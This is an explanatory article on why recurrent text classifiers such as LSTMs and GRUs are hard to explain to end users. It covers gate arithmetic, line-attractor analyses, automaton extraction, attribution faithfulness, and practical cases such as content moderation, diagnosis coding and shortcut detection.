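# Explaining recurrent text classifiers to end users: why it is hard, and what word-level and phrase-level methods achieve

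## How a recurrent network classifies a text, and what an explanation of it is

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, spam and legitimate email, or urgent and routine messages to a clinic. A recurrent neural network processes the words one at a time and keeps a running summary of them in a vector of numbers called the hidden state. After the last word, it converts the hidden state into a probability for each class. The two standard designs are the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), introduced in 2014. Both classify text well, but their output doesn't include reasons. An end user, meaning a person without machine-learning training who acts on a prediction or is affected by it, gets a label and a percentage. Most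 attempts to explain such predictions mark the words that counted for or against the label, and judging those attempts requires knowing what the network computes.

### From words to a class

To classify the review "The food was not good", a recurrent network first looks up each word's embedding, a vector stored in a table that covers the network's whole vocabulary. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) trained a typical network on film reviews of 2 to 52 words, using 300 numbers for each embedding and 168 for the hidden state.

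Call the five word vectors $x_1$ to $x_5$ and let the hidden state start at zero. In the plain recurrent network, each word updates the hidden state by one rule:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + V h_{t-1} + b)$$

$W$ and $V$ are matrices of weights and $b$ is a vector of constants. Training sets all three, and the network uses the same values at every step. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. Each state is computed from the current word and the previous state, so $h_1$ depends on "The", $h_2$ on "The food", and $h_5$ on all five words and their order.

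A linear layer then multiplies the last hidden state $h_T$ by one more matrix, which gives one number per class, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$z = W_{out} h_T, \qquad p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

If the logits for the review were 1.5 for "negative" and −0.5 for "positive", the probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Attribution methods often explain a logit rather than the probability, because the logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state.

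Murdoch and colleagues' LSTM was more accurate than logistic regression. It classified 87.2% of the film reviews correctly, against 83.2% for a regression that ignores word order. On longer Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, averaging 160 words, its error was 4.6%, against 5.7% for a regression on short word sequences. They did little tuning, so the differences are rough. They still give an idea of how much accuracy is lost by using a regression, which is easier to interpret because every word or word sequence has one fixed coefficient that anybody can look up.

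### What the gates do

The plain network is hard to train on long texts. Training passes the error at the end of the text back through all the steps, and the signal tends to fade along the way (the vanishing gradient problem). Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, write that recent inputs therefore get most of the credit and the network learns solutions that neglect the beginning of the sequence, though in a review the first words may matter as much as the last.

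The LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, which works as a memory, and three gates that regulate it. A gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1 that sets how much of another vector passes through. In the equations, σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into that range, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
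$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The candidate vector $g_t$ holds the new content that could enter the cell at step t. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell content remains; despite its name, a value near 1 means keeping. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell content passes into the hidden state. When an element of $f_t$ is close to 1 and the matching element of $i_t$ is close to 0, the matching element of the cell barely changes as the network reads a word. The cell can therefore retain some information about "not" until the network reads "good".

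Arras and colleagues stress that designers meant the gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. One family of scoring methods relies on this premise. The equations don't separate these roles so cleanly, because each gate depends on the current word and the previous hidden state, so every word helps set how much of the other words gets through. At the sizes Murdoch and colleagues used, the four weight blocks contain a total of about 315,000 numbers.

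The GRU makes do with two gates and no separate cell. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed it as a simpler relative of the LSTM. In the notation of Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, it runs:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + V_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
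$$u_t = \sigma(W_u x_t + V_u h_{t-1} + b_u)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + r_t \odot V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$h_t = (1 - u_t) \odot g_t + u_t \odot h_{t-1}$$

When the reset gate $r_t$ is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current word. The update gate $u_t$ sets how much of the old hidden state carries over. (Cho and colleagues apply the reset gate before the matrix $V_g$ rather than after it, but its role is the same.) Because $u_t$ and $1 - u_t$ add up to one, each new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate. A GRU can therefore add new content only by reducing the weight of the old, whereas an LSTM has separate forget and input gates and can add new content while keeping the old.

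### Two directions and several layers

When a left-to-right network processes a word, it has no information about the words that follow. A bidirectional network adds a second recurrent network that runs from the last word to the first. For classification, Du and colleagues join the final states of the two networks and pass the combined vector to the output layer. Each final state covers the whole text, but the networks handle a phrase like "not good" differently. The backward network processes "good" first and has to revise what it has stored when it reaches "not", while the forward network only has to keep "not" in its state until it processes "good".

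Layers can also be stacked, with the hidden states of each layer serving as the input sequence of the next. Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013) measured what both extensions add in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, though for speech and with a single run per network. Going from one layer to five cut the error rate in recognising speech sounds from 23.9% to 18.4%. With three layers and about the same number of weights, the bidirectional network had an error rate of 18.6%, compared with 19.6% for the one-way network. They also describe even a single-layer recurrent network as "deep in time". In a Yelp review of 160 words, for example, the first word goes through 160 rounds of the update rule before it reaches the output.

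### Where recurrent classifiers stand in 2026

Recurrent networks no longer lead in language processing. Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let each word draw directly on other words, first overtook them in machine translation and then became the standard architecture for language models. *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026) partly attributes this to training efficiency. A transformer can process a training text in parallel, whereas a classical recurrent network must process it one word at a time.

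*Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) describes a family of designs that again compress the text so far into a running state. They include RWKV, which recasts attention as a recurrence, and Mamba, a state-space model that recomputes its update from the input at every step. Their updates are linear in the old state, with no tanh around it, which makes parallel training possible. xLSTM, an extension of the LSTM, combines layers of this kind with sequential ones. In *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026), Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, including Hochreiter, found that xLSTM outperformed Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet in most of their comparisons on program code and time series.

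Large language models now often combine recurrence with attention. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a model of seven billion weights with recurrent ones. The hybrid reached the original's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 49% less training text. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven strong open-weight models as of September 2026. Five of them contain recurrent layers, and all eleven keep some form of attention.

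Plain text classification is now usually a choice between fine-tuned transformers such as BERT and large models that follow a written prompt. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) puts the cost of classifying a million film reviews at about $25 with BERT and $843 with GPT-4o. LSTMs and GRUs are still used where data or computing power is limited. A single pass through one takes fewer than 10 million arithmetic operations, compared with at least 89.5 billion for the transformers in *Mental Multi-class Classification on Social Media* (2025).

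Recurrent networks can still outperform transformers on moderate amounts of data. In *Benchmarking PyCaret AutoML Against BiLSTM for Fine-Grained Emotion Classification* (2026), a bidirectional LSTM recognised 20 emotions with 89% accuracy, a GRU with 88%, and a transformer without pre-training with 87%. But a linear classifier on word frequencies reached 88.11%. Anyone who needs to explain predictions on such a task should first check whether it requires a recurrent network.

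### What counts as an explanation

A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as the one that sent a customer's complaint to the wrong department. A global explanation covers the whole model, which is what the company's auditor needs to understand how the classifier treats complaints in general. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) combines this distinction with a second one, between self-explaining methods, which produce the explanation as part of the prediction process, and post hoc methods, which need extra computation after the prediction. A small decision tree is both global and self-explaining, since people can read the rules that produce every prediction.

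Nobody can read a recurrent network directly, but there are two ways to get explanations. One is to build a different network that shows its evidence as it predicts, for instance through attention weights, or by selecting a subset of the words, called a rationale, and predicting from that alone. The other is to leave the trained network as it is and explain its predictions post hoc. Post hoc methods are broadly applicable and don't require modifying or retraining the model, as Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Their drawback, according to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), is that they rely on approximations separate from the model's own computation. However, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that models described as "inherently interpretable" have to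 pass the same tests as post hoc methods.

The most important post hoc methods for recurrent classifiers produce attribution scores. An attribution score measures how much a piece of the input counted for or against one class, called the target class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as the narrow problem of splitting one prediction into contributions, and warns against reading the result as a causal effect. Many scores do not measure how the prediction would change if someone altered a word.

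The pieces of text that receive scores are called features, and the natural feature for an end user is the word. The network works on 300 numbers per word, so an explanation method has to condense them into one score. Current transformers split words into fragments; *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a blood pressure reading, 68/40, which is split into several pieces. Recurrent classifiers built on word vectors mostly avoid this problem, but their vocabulary is limited. Cho and colleagues, for example, kept the 15,000 most frequent words of each language and mapped all others to a single "unknown" symbol. If a heat map from such a network highlights a rare name, any other rare word in that place would have had the same effect.

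Single words are often too small a unit for explaining a classification. Du and colleagues use the sentence "I do not dislike cabin cruisers", where "dislike" is negative but "not dislike" isn't. Murdoch and colleagues give the example "used to be my favorite", a negative phrase that contains a strongly positive word. Scoring phrases, meaning unbroken runs of words, captures such cases, but there are many more phrases than words to score. A text of T words contains T(T + 1)/2 phrases, which is 15 for the restaurant review above and 12,880 for a Yelp review of average length. Readers don't want that many scores, so a phrase method also has to choose which ones to show.

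These explanations can be judged by their faithfulness, which is how accurately they reflect what drove the model's prediction, and by their plausibility, which is how convincing they look to people. Jacovi and Goldberg show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, using the example of a system that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its explanations will sound sensible, but nothing ties them to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it encourages unwarranted trust.

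They therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions, but the highlights would not show the model's reasons. Sun therefore treats utility, whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as a third quality alongside the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider perfect faithfulness out of reach, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task and kind of input.

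### A two-word test case

Whether a score is faithful is hard to check on a real LSTM, because nobody knows the right answer independently. A toy classifier small enough to work out by hand avoids the problem. It reads a text word by word and keeps a running sentiment score, to which each word contributes

$$s = v(1 - 2n)$$

Here v is the sentiment of the word being read, 1 for "good" and 0 for "not", and n is 1 if "not" came earlier and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − 2n is therefore −1 after a "not" and 1 otherwise.

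| Text | n at the word "good" | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | – | 0 |
| not | – | 0 |
| good | 0 | 1 |
| not good | 1 | −1 |
| good not | 0 | 1 |

"Not" has no sentiment of its own. It only changes the score of a "good" that comes after it, so "good not" still scores 1. "Not good" scores −1, and although the model is fully known, its formula does not determine how to divide that score between the two words, since countless pairs of numbers add up to −1. Heat maps over words rest on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. That assumption fails here, and the scoring methods divide the −1 differently.

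The toy example is simplified in that its factor jumps between 1 and −1, while a real gate lies between 0 and 1. A real gate can shrink the contribution of "good" to almost nothing, but it cannot flip the sign alone. Some newer recurrent layers can flip signs. The update rule that Merrill and colleagues use multiplies part of the stored state by a factor containing 1 − 2β, with β between 0 and 1, so the factor turns negative once β passes one half. However, this reverses what is already in memory, not the next word.

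In an LSTM, the minus sign has to come from the candidate, whose tanh can be negative. Suppose the hidden state holds n, which is 1 after "not" and 0 otherwise, and the weights make the candidate tanh(v − 2n), where v is 1 for "good" and 0 for a neutral word. Then "good" alone gives about 0.76, and "good" after "not" gives about −0.76. But a neutral word after "not" would give about −0.96, so the input gate must be nearly shut for neutral words and open for "good". Even in this hand-built case, the effect of "not" depends on the memory, the candidate, and a gate that responds to a different word.

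## Why the network's inner workings do not translate into reasons

The owner of a trained recurrent classifier can print every weight, and every number in the hidden state after each word. But a customer whose complaint went to the wrong department wants a reason such as "the word 'refund' sent it to billing", and these numbers don't provide one. They are hard to translate into reasons because of how the network stores information, how its gates combine words and how long a word's effect lasts. Researchers have nevertheless found simple, describable behaviour inside some sentiment classifiers.

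### Hundreds of units without names

A unit is one position in the hidden state or the cell state. Because a logit is a weighted sum of the hidden units, very different states can lead to the same prediction. With two units and both weights set to 1, the states (0.8, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.5) both give a logit of 0.7. Training adjusts the network based only on its output, so it doesn't push any single unit to represent a single idea such as "poor service".

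Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, plotted all the units of an LSTM over the first 150 words of a positive and a negative review, and described the curves as inscrutable at a glance. They also cite earlier work in which units with a recognisable behaviour mattered no more to performance than the others, so focusing on the few readable units can mislead even if each is read correctly. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) notes that traditional analysis treats each unit as a separate variable, which becomes difficult with hundreds of units.

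### Gates tie each word to its neighbours

An LSTM has no fixed coefficient for "good", as a logistic regression does, because it multiplies the input gate by the candidate, and both depend on the earlier words as well as the current one. Murdoch and colleagues approximate each factor by a sum of parts. Leaving out the constants, and writing x for the part from the current word and h for the part from earlier words, the product becomes:

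$$i \cdot g \approx (i_x + i_h)(g_x + g_h) = i_x g_x + i_x g_h + i_h g_x + i_h g_h$$

The two middle terms depend on the current word and the earlier words together. Suppose that in one unit, at the end of "not good", "good" contributes 0.5 to the gate and 0.9 to the candidate, while "not" contributes −0.4 and −1.5. The gate is then 0.1, the candidate is −0.6, and their product is −0.06. This product is the sum of 0.45 from "good" alone, 0.60 from "not" alone, and −1.11 from the two words together. The joint part makes the product negative, and there is no arithmetic basis for assigning that part to either word.

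The networks use these interactions. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, shuffled the words of Yelp reviews before passing them to trained networks. Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points for a GRU and by a similar amount for the other gated networks, leaving them roughly as accurate as a model that ignores word order. The plain recurrent network had no comparable drop, and its scores for "awesome" hardly changed when "not" came first. Gates therefore supply much of the accuracy that justifies using these networks, but they also prevent any table of word weights from fully describing the networks.

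Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, measured how strongly two words depend on each other inside an LSTM. They used contextual decomposition, a method that estimates the part of the hidden state due to chosen words. For two sets of words A and B, their measure is:

$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A \cup B} - (h_A + h_B) \rVert}{\lVert h_{A \cup B} \rVert}$$

If the two contributions add up, the ratio is 0. With the toy classifier's scores as the contributions, "not good" gives |−1 − (0 + 1)| / |−1| = 2, so the interaction is twice as large in magnitude as the combined score.

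In a one-layer LSTM with 400 units, trained to predict the next word of English text, the measure was higher for pairs of words that were close together in the sentence. Among pairs the same distance apart, it was generally higher for those separated by fewer grammatical links. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions" and four from "the".

Saphra and Lopez also trained networks on artificial sequences in which an opening symbol predicts a closing one, as "either" predicts "or". The networks learned the rule faster when the stretch between the symbols was already familiar, but then predicted the closing symbol poorly across unfamiliar stretches, because they had tied the opening symbol to the material after it. These networks were language models, and contextual decomposition is itself an approximation, so the numbers don't transfer directly to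 classifiers. The results still suggest that an LSTM builds up phrases and links words most strongly within grammatical units, which supports scoring phrases as well as words.

### Forgetting and saturation

At every step the LSTM multiplies the old cell content by the forget gate, so what remains of a word is a product of all the later gate values. Take one unit reading "The food was not good", with forget gates of 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 at the last four words. Of the content stored at "The", the share left at the end is

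$$0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.9 \approx 0.23$$

Most of the loss happens at "not", where the gate is 0.3. The word therefore affects the result by erasing stored content, without necessarily adding any. Over a long review, small differences between gates lead to very large differences in how much content remains. After 160 steps, a constant gate of 0.9 leaves about 0.00000005 of the content, 0.99 leaves 20%, and 0.999 leaves 85%. Arras and colleagues therefore state that the forget gate must be at or close to one for all words to get equal credit during training.

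Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, recorded how often the gates of trained LSTMs were below 0.1 or above 0.9. They found several cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and called these cells nearly perfect integrators. By the arithmetic above, though, a cell whose forget gate stays just over 0.9 loses nearly all its stored information within a paragraph. A cell needs a forget gate much closer to 1 to carry information from the start of a long review to its end.

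A further problem is saturation, in which a unit's output barely changes when its input changes. Suppose six enthusiastic words each add 1 to a cell, which then holds 6. The hidden state receives tanh(6), or 0.99999. Without any one of the words it would receive tanh(5), or 0.99991. The slope of tanh at 6 is about 0.00002, so gradient-based methods, which measure the effect of tiny changes, assign almost no influence to any of the six words, even though removing all six would reduce the value to 0. Gates near 0 or 1 are also saturated. If "not" drives an input gate down to 0.007, the slope there is also about 0.007, so the word that shut the gate appears to have almost no effect on it.

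In Karpathy and colleagues' three-layer LSTMs, the gates of the upper layers were often saturated, working almost like on-off switches, while those of the first layer mostly took intermediate values. The pattern appeared in all their models, and they write that they struggled to explain it. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) applies the same saturation statistics to a small GRU. Some of its cells acted as memory for much of the time, but the paper describes such results as "not easy to interpret".

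### Layers and directions

Stacked layers give each word many routes to the output. In a one-layer network, the first word of a 160-word review has only one route. In a two-layer network it has 160, because its influence can move up to the second layer at any of the 160 steps. A three-layer network has 12,880 routes for that word, even when each update is counted as one link and the gates inside it are ignored. Each route can strengthen or weaken the word's effect, and the output reflects the combined result.

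A bidirectional network also reads the text backward, so an explanation has to combine two traces. In a one-layer network reading a 160-word text, the first word passes through 160 updates in the forward direction and only one in the backward direction. Karpathy and colleagues found that a second layer helped predict text but that a third gave mixed results, so anyone who must explain a classifier has reason to ask whether each extra layer is worth adding.

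### Attempts to read single units

The most direct response is to look for individual units whose behavior makes sense. Karpathy and colleagues did this with LSTMs trained to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or the Linux source code. One cell's activation started high at the beginning of each line and fell with every character until the next line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or became more active as the code's indentation deepened. The quotation cell tracked quotations over about 230 characters, although the training signal reached back only 100. These cells show that an LSTM can learn clear rules without being programmed with them.

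Murdoch and colleagues point out that most of the cells had no interpretation, and that it is unclear how the interpretable ones combine to produce a prediction. A cell that tracks quotation marks is also easy to identify because quotation marks are a formal feature of the text. A classifier that sorts messages by urgency has no particular need for such a cell.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a unit that matters far more to classification. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units for a month on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character). A linear classifier using all 4,096 units of the network's final state then identified the sentiment of film reviews with 92.88% accuracy, and a threshold on one unit alone reached 92.30%. When they fixed that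 unit at 1 during text generation, the network produced mostly praise, and at −1 mostly complaints. The unit therefore influences the network's output and does not merely correlate with sentiment.

Even so, the unit is of little use to an end user. Its value is a running sentiment score, so saying that it is low only repeats that the review is negative. The reasons lie in whatever changed the score, including the other 4,095 units. The result also depended on the kind of text. On Yelp reviews, the full network reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier on short word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggest that a model trained on product reviews misses things that matter for restaurants, such as hospitality and location.

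### A viewer for specialists

LSTMVis, an interactive program by Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), searches for groups of units instead of single ones. It plots each unit's activation as a line along the words of a text. The user marks a phrase and sets a threshold, and the program selects the units that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. It then searches a large collection of text for passages where many of the same units are active and lists the 50 best matches. With a language model of two layers and 650 units, marking a noun phrase such as "a very marked improvement" returned almost only other noun phrases.

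Strobelt and colleagues found that single units rarely had a meaning in text, apart from a few that responded to quotation marks, brackets and commas. In a network trained on chord sequences from pop songs, however, single units did follow standard progressions. Displays with more than 500 units became hard to analyse as a whole. They add that the program provides clues about the network but cannot confirm a hypothesis, which the user must test by other means.

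They designed it for "architects", who develop new networks, and "trainers", who apply known designs to their own field, and left end users for future work. Their examples of end users are data scientists and product engineers, who know far more about machine learning than a patient or a customer. Even among visitors to the project's website, a largely technical audience, only about 10% tried the online demo.

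### A line of stable states

The best evidence against calling these networks unintelligible comes from treating the whole hidden state as a point that moves with each word. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, on three collections of film and Yelp reviews. They recorded each network's hidden states on 1,000 test texts and looked for the few directions along which the states varied most. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation. In untrained networks, the variation was spread over many more directions.

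They then searched for fixed points, states that stay almost unchanged when the network receives an empty input. If F is the update rule and N the number of units, a fixed point makes this quantity nearly zero:

$$q = \frac{1}{N} \lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert^2$$

A search starting from many states that the network visits in normal use found about 500 approximate fixed points per architecture, which are states that barely change without new input. These points lay close to a single curve, called a line attractor, that ran in the direction the output layer uses to tell positive from negative. The network's position along the line represents its current classification of the text. "Delicious" moves it one way and "mediocre" the other, while neutral words leave it roughly where it was.

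Near a fixed point, a linear rule approximates the update:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J_{rec}\, \Delta h_{t-1} + J_{inp}\, x_t$$

Here Δh is the distance from the fixed point, and the two matrices J hold the slopes of the update with respect to the old state and to the input word. A word followed by k others contributes $J_{rec}^k J_{inp} x$ to the final state, whatever the other words are. Most of that contribution decays quickly, but it lasts for about 1,000 words along the slowest-decaying direction and about 100 along the next two. The average Yelp review has 175 words. So each word moves the state along the line by a nearly fixed amount, and the amounts add up. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the network is mainly counting positive and negative words.

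That is almost the table of word weights that the gates seemed to rule out. How much it explains depends on how well the approximation holds. For a single step, the linear rule missed the true state by around 10%. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and a linear copy of the LSTM classified much worse than the original. But a linear model trained from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM's accuracy, so the task needs little more than counting words. On the IMDB film reviews, a simple word count beat the LSTM by 88.53% to 86.93%, though an LSTM in the 2020 follow-up scored 91.59%. A network may well look simpler on such a task than on one where word order matters more.

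Tasks with more classes have more complicated geometry. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) reports that a network sorting texts into N unordered classes keeps its evidence on a shape with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes. Star ratings take two dimensions, one for sentiment and one for intensity. Work on intent detection, which sorts requests by what the user wants done, continues this approach, most recently in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026).

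### What "not" does to the state

Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledged that counting words can't explain how a network handles "not good". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied this problem with an artificial language much like the two-word test case. "Good" counted 1 and "bad" −1, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. The trained network again had a line of stable states. "Not" pushed the state off the line, to a region where "good" moved it in the negative direction. The state returned to the line once the effect of "not" ended.

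Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for such words in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to the next word. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" had large effects, but so did "two" and "poisoning", which few people would have listed. A plane captured 96.2% of the variance in the sideways movement of the network's state. This movement faded quickly, with average time constants of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. When the researchers removed the movement in this plane at every step, the network stopped handling context but still added up positive and negative words. The network also gave extra weight to words at the beginning and end of a review.

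They then rebuilt the behaviour in a much simpler model, which gives each word a fixed weight β and a second weight β′ that applies only after a modifier. In its simplest form the score is

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_t \left( \beta_t + m_t\, \beta'_t \right)$$

where $m_t$ is the remaining strength of earlier modifiers. Suppose "good" has β = 1 and β′ = −2, and "not" starts at strength 1 and fades with a time constant of 4.3 words. Directly after "not", the strength is 0.79 and "good" counts −0.58. Five words after it, the strength is 0.31 and "good" counts +0.38, so the negation no longer reverses it.

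The full version has 400 modifiers and three sets of extra weights. It classified 95.63% of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.57% for the plain word count and 95.84% for the GRU, so it recovered about 90% of the GRU's advantage over the word count. The analysis explains how such a network treats negation, but it covers only networks that read in one direction.

### Networks as finite automata

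Another way to simplify a network is to replace it with a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. Anyone can follow such a table by hand. The test case needs two states, "no 'not' so far" and "after 'not'". The word "good" adds 1 in the first state and subtracts 1 in the second.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts these tables with L\*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. The first is whether a particular string belongs to the class, which is determined by running the network on the string. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct. To check this, Weiss and colleagues divide the network's states into regions and build a second, rough automaton from them. Where the two automata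 disagree on a string, they run the network on it. If the network's classification contradicts the proposed automaton, the string becomes a counterexample. Otherwise, they divide the regions more finely.

This works very well on small artificial languages. The method recovered the exact rules from networks trained on seven standard two-symbol test languages, in under two seconds each. It also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One LSTM was trained to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

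But the method never produced a usable automaton for that same network. After three minutes it proposed one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Real vocabularies make the problem worse, since a table with only ten states would need 900,000 entries for the 90,000 words in Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's Yelp data.

Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) confirm in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* that exact learning doesn't scale to natural language, and that earlier methods which do scale are imprecise. Their alternative uses weighted automata, in which each word has a matrix of transition weights, and improved precision on two language datasets. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) turns these matrices into an explanation method and evaluates it on two tasks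 for developers, pretraining and generating inputs that fool the network.

### What an end user could take from this

The line-attractor work does yield an explanation that a lay reader can understand: the network adds up favourable and unfavourable words, and "not" reverses the effect of the next few words. An auditor could use this to anticipate mistakes, such as when "not" stands far from the word it negates. However, the explanation is global and applies to sentiment. Someone who wants to know why a particular message was classified as urgent needs an explanation based on the words in that message.

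The position on the line can't supply a reason for the prediction, since it is only the prediction in another form. The movement each word causes could, but a list of those movements is a set of attribution scores, and it would be unreliable for long texts because the linear rule's errors accumulate. Maheswaranathan et al. and Weiss et al. also checked their accounts against the networks, not with people who had to act on a prediction.

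For some tasks, the analysis points to a simpler solution. On the Yelp reviews, the word count with modifiers was only 0.21 percentage points less accurate than the GRU, or about two more errors per thousand reviews. A company that has to justify such predictions could use that model instead of the network and show people the weights it applied.

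## Where unexplained predictions stand in the way of use

People need reasons for a prediction when they have to respond to it. A website that sorts film reviews into positive and negative can do without reasons, because a wrong label does little harm. What people need from an explanation depends on their role. The person affected wants grounds to contest the prediction, the operator (whoever works with the classifier's output) wants to know when to overrule it, and the developer wants to find faults in the model. An explanation that helps one of them may be useless to the others.

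### Contesting a removed post

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, give the example of a blogger who is told only that a post was offensive and has been removed. They suggest that the notice may also have to list the words the system flagged.

A list of the words behind a decision gives the user something specific to dispute. Suppose a fraud filter removes a post that reads "Never send money to anyone who promises guaranteed returns". If the notice highlights "guaranteed returns", the author can reply that the post warns against such offers. If the notice gives only the label "fraud", the author has to guess whether the filter reacted to the wording, a link or an earlier post.

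The list is useful only if it is faithful to what the network reacted to. If the network reacted to "send money" and the list omits that phrase, the author will argue against a reason that played no part in the decision, and a reworded post may disappear too.

### Overruling a suggested diagnosis code

Hospitals translate clinical notes into standard diagnosis codes for billing and statistics. A classifier can suggest codes, which a trained coder accepts or rejects. Suppose a note contains the line "chest X-ray shows no pneumonia" and the classifier suggests the code for pneumonia. If it highlights "pneumonia", as some coding networks do using attention weights, the coder can go straight to that line, see the "no" and reject the code. Without a highlight, the coder has to read the whole note and loses most of the time the suggestion would have saved.

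Highlights help the coder decide what to check only if they look odd more often for wrong codes than for correct ones. They don't have to give a full reason here, because the coder has the text and knows how to judge it. Suppose 10 of 100 suggested codes are wrong, and the highlights look odd for 6 of those 10 but for only 9 of the 90 correct ones. A coder who checks just the 15 odd cases finds 6 of the 10 errors. In that group, 40% of the codes are wrong, compared with about 5% in the rest.

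The network's own probability might sort the cases as well as explanations do, if codes given a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time. A hospital should compare the two before paying for an explanation tool. User studies are needed to measure how well people use highlights to catch errors.

### Finding an author's name among the topic cues

Poerner and colleagues found a good example of a fault in the 20 newsgroups corpus, a collection of posts from twenty discussion forums that researchers use to test topic classifiers. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the corpus, 11 of them in posts from the electronics forum, sci.electronics. If the name were unrelated to the forum and the forums were similar in size, fewer than one of the 13 would be expected there. A network trained on the corpus can therefore improve its training accuracy by treating the name as evidence of electronics.

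One network apparently relied on a writer's name to classify his post. When Poerner and colleagues explained its classification of a post by Joel Kolstad about measuring distance with radio waves, the scoring method marked "Kolstad" as relevant, although the person who marked the relevant words by hand had not. The network was convolutional, meaning it looks at short windows of words and keeps no running state, but a recurrent network trained on the same posts could learn the same shortcut.

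Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault. The test posts come from the same forums, so the name is probably a good cue there too and raises the measured accuracy. But the name becomes a misleading cue when Kolstad writes about cars. A developer who sees the highlight can delete names and email headers, train the network again and check how far the accuracy falls.

Poerner and colleagues want explanations to be faithful rather than plausible, which creates a conflict between the needs of end users and developers. A highlighted surname looks like a mistake in the explanation to an end user, so a company might be tempted to tune its tool until it stops highlighting such words. Developers would then no longer see that the classifier relies on the surname, which was the tool's most useful finding.

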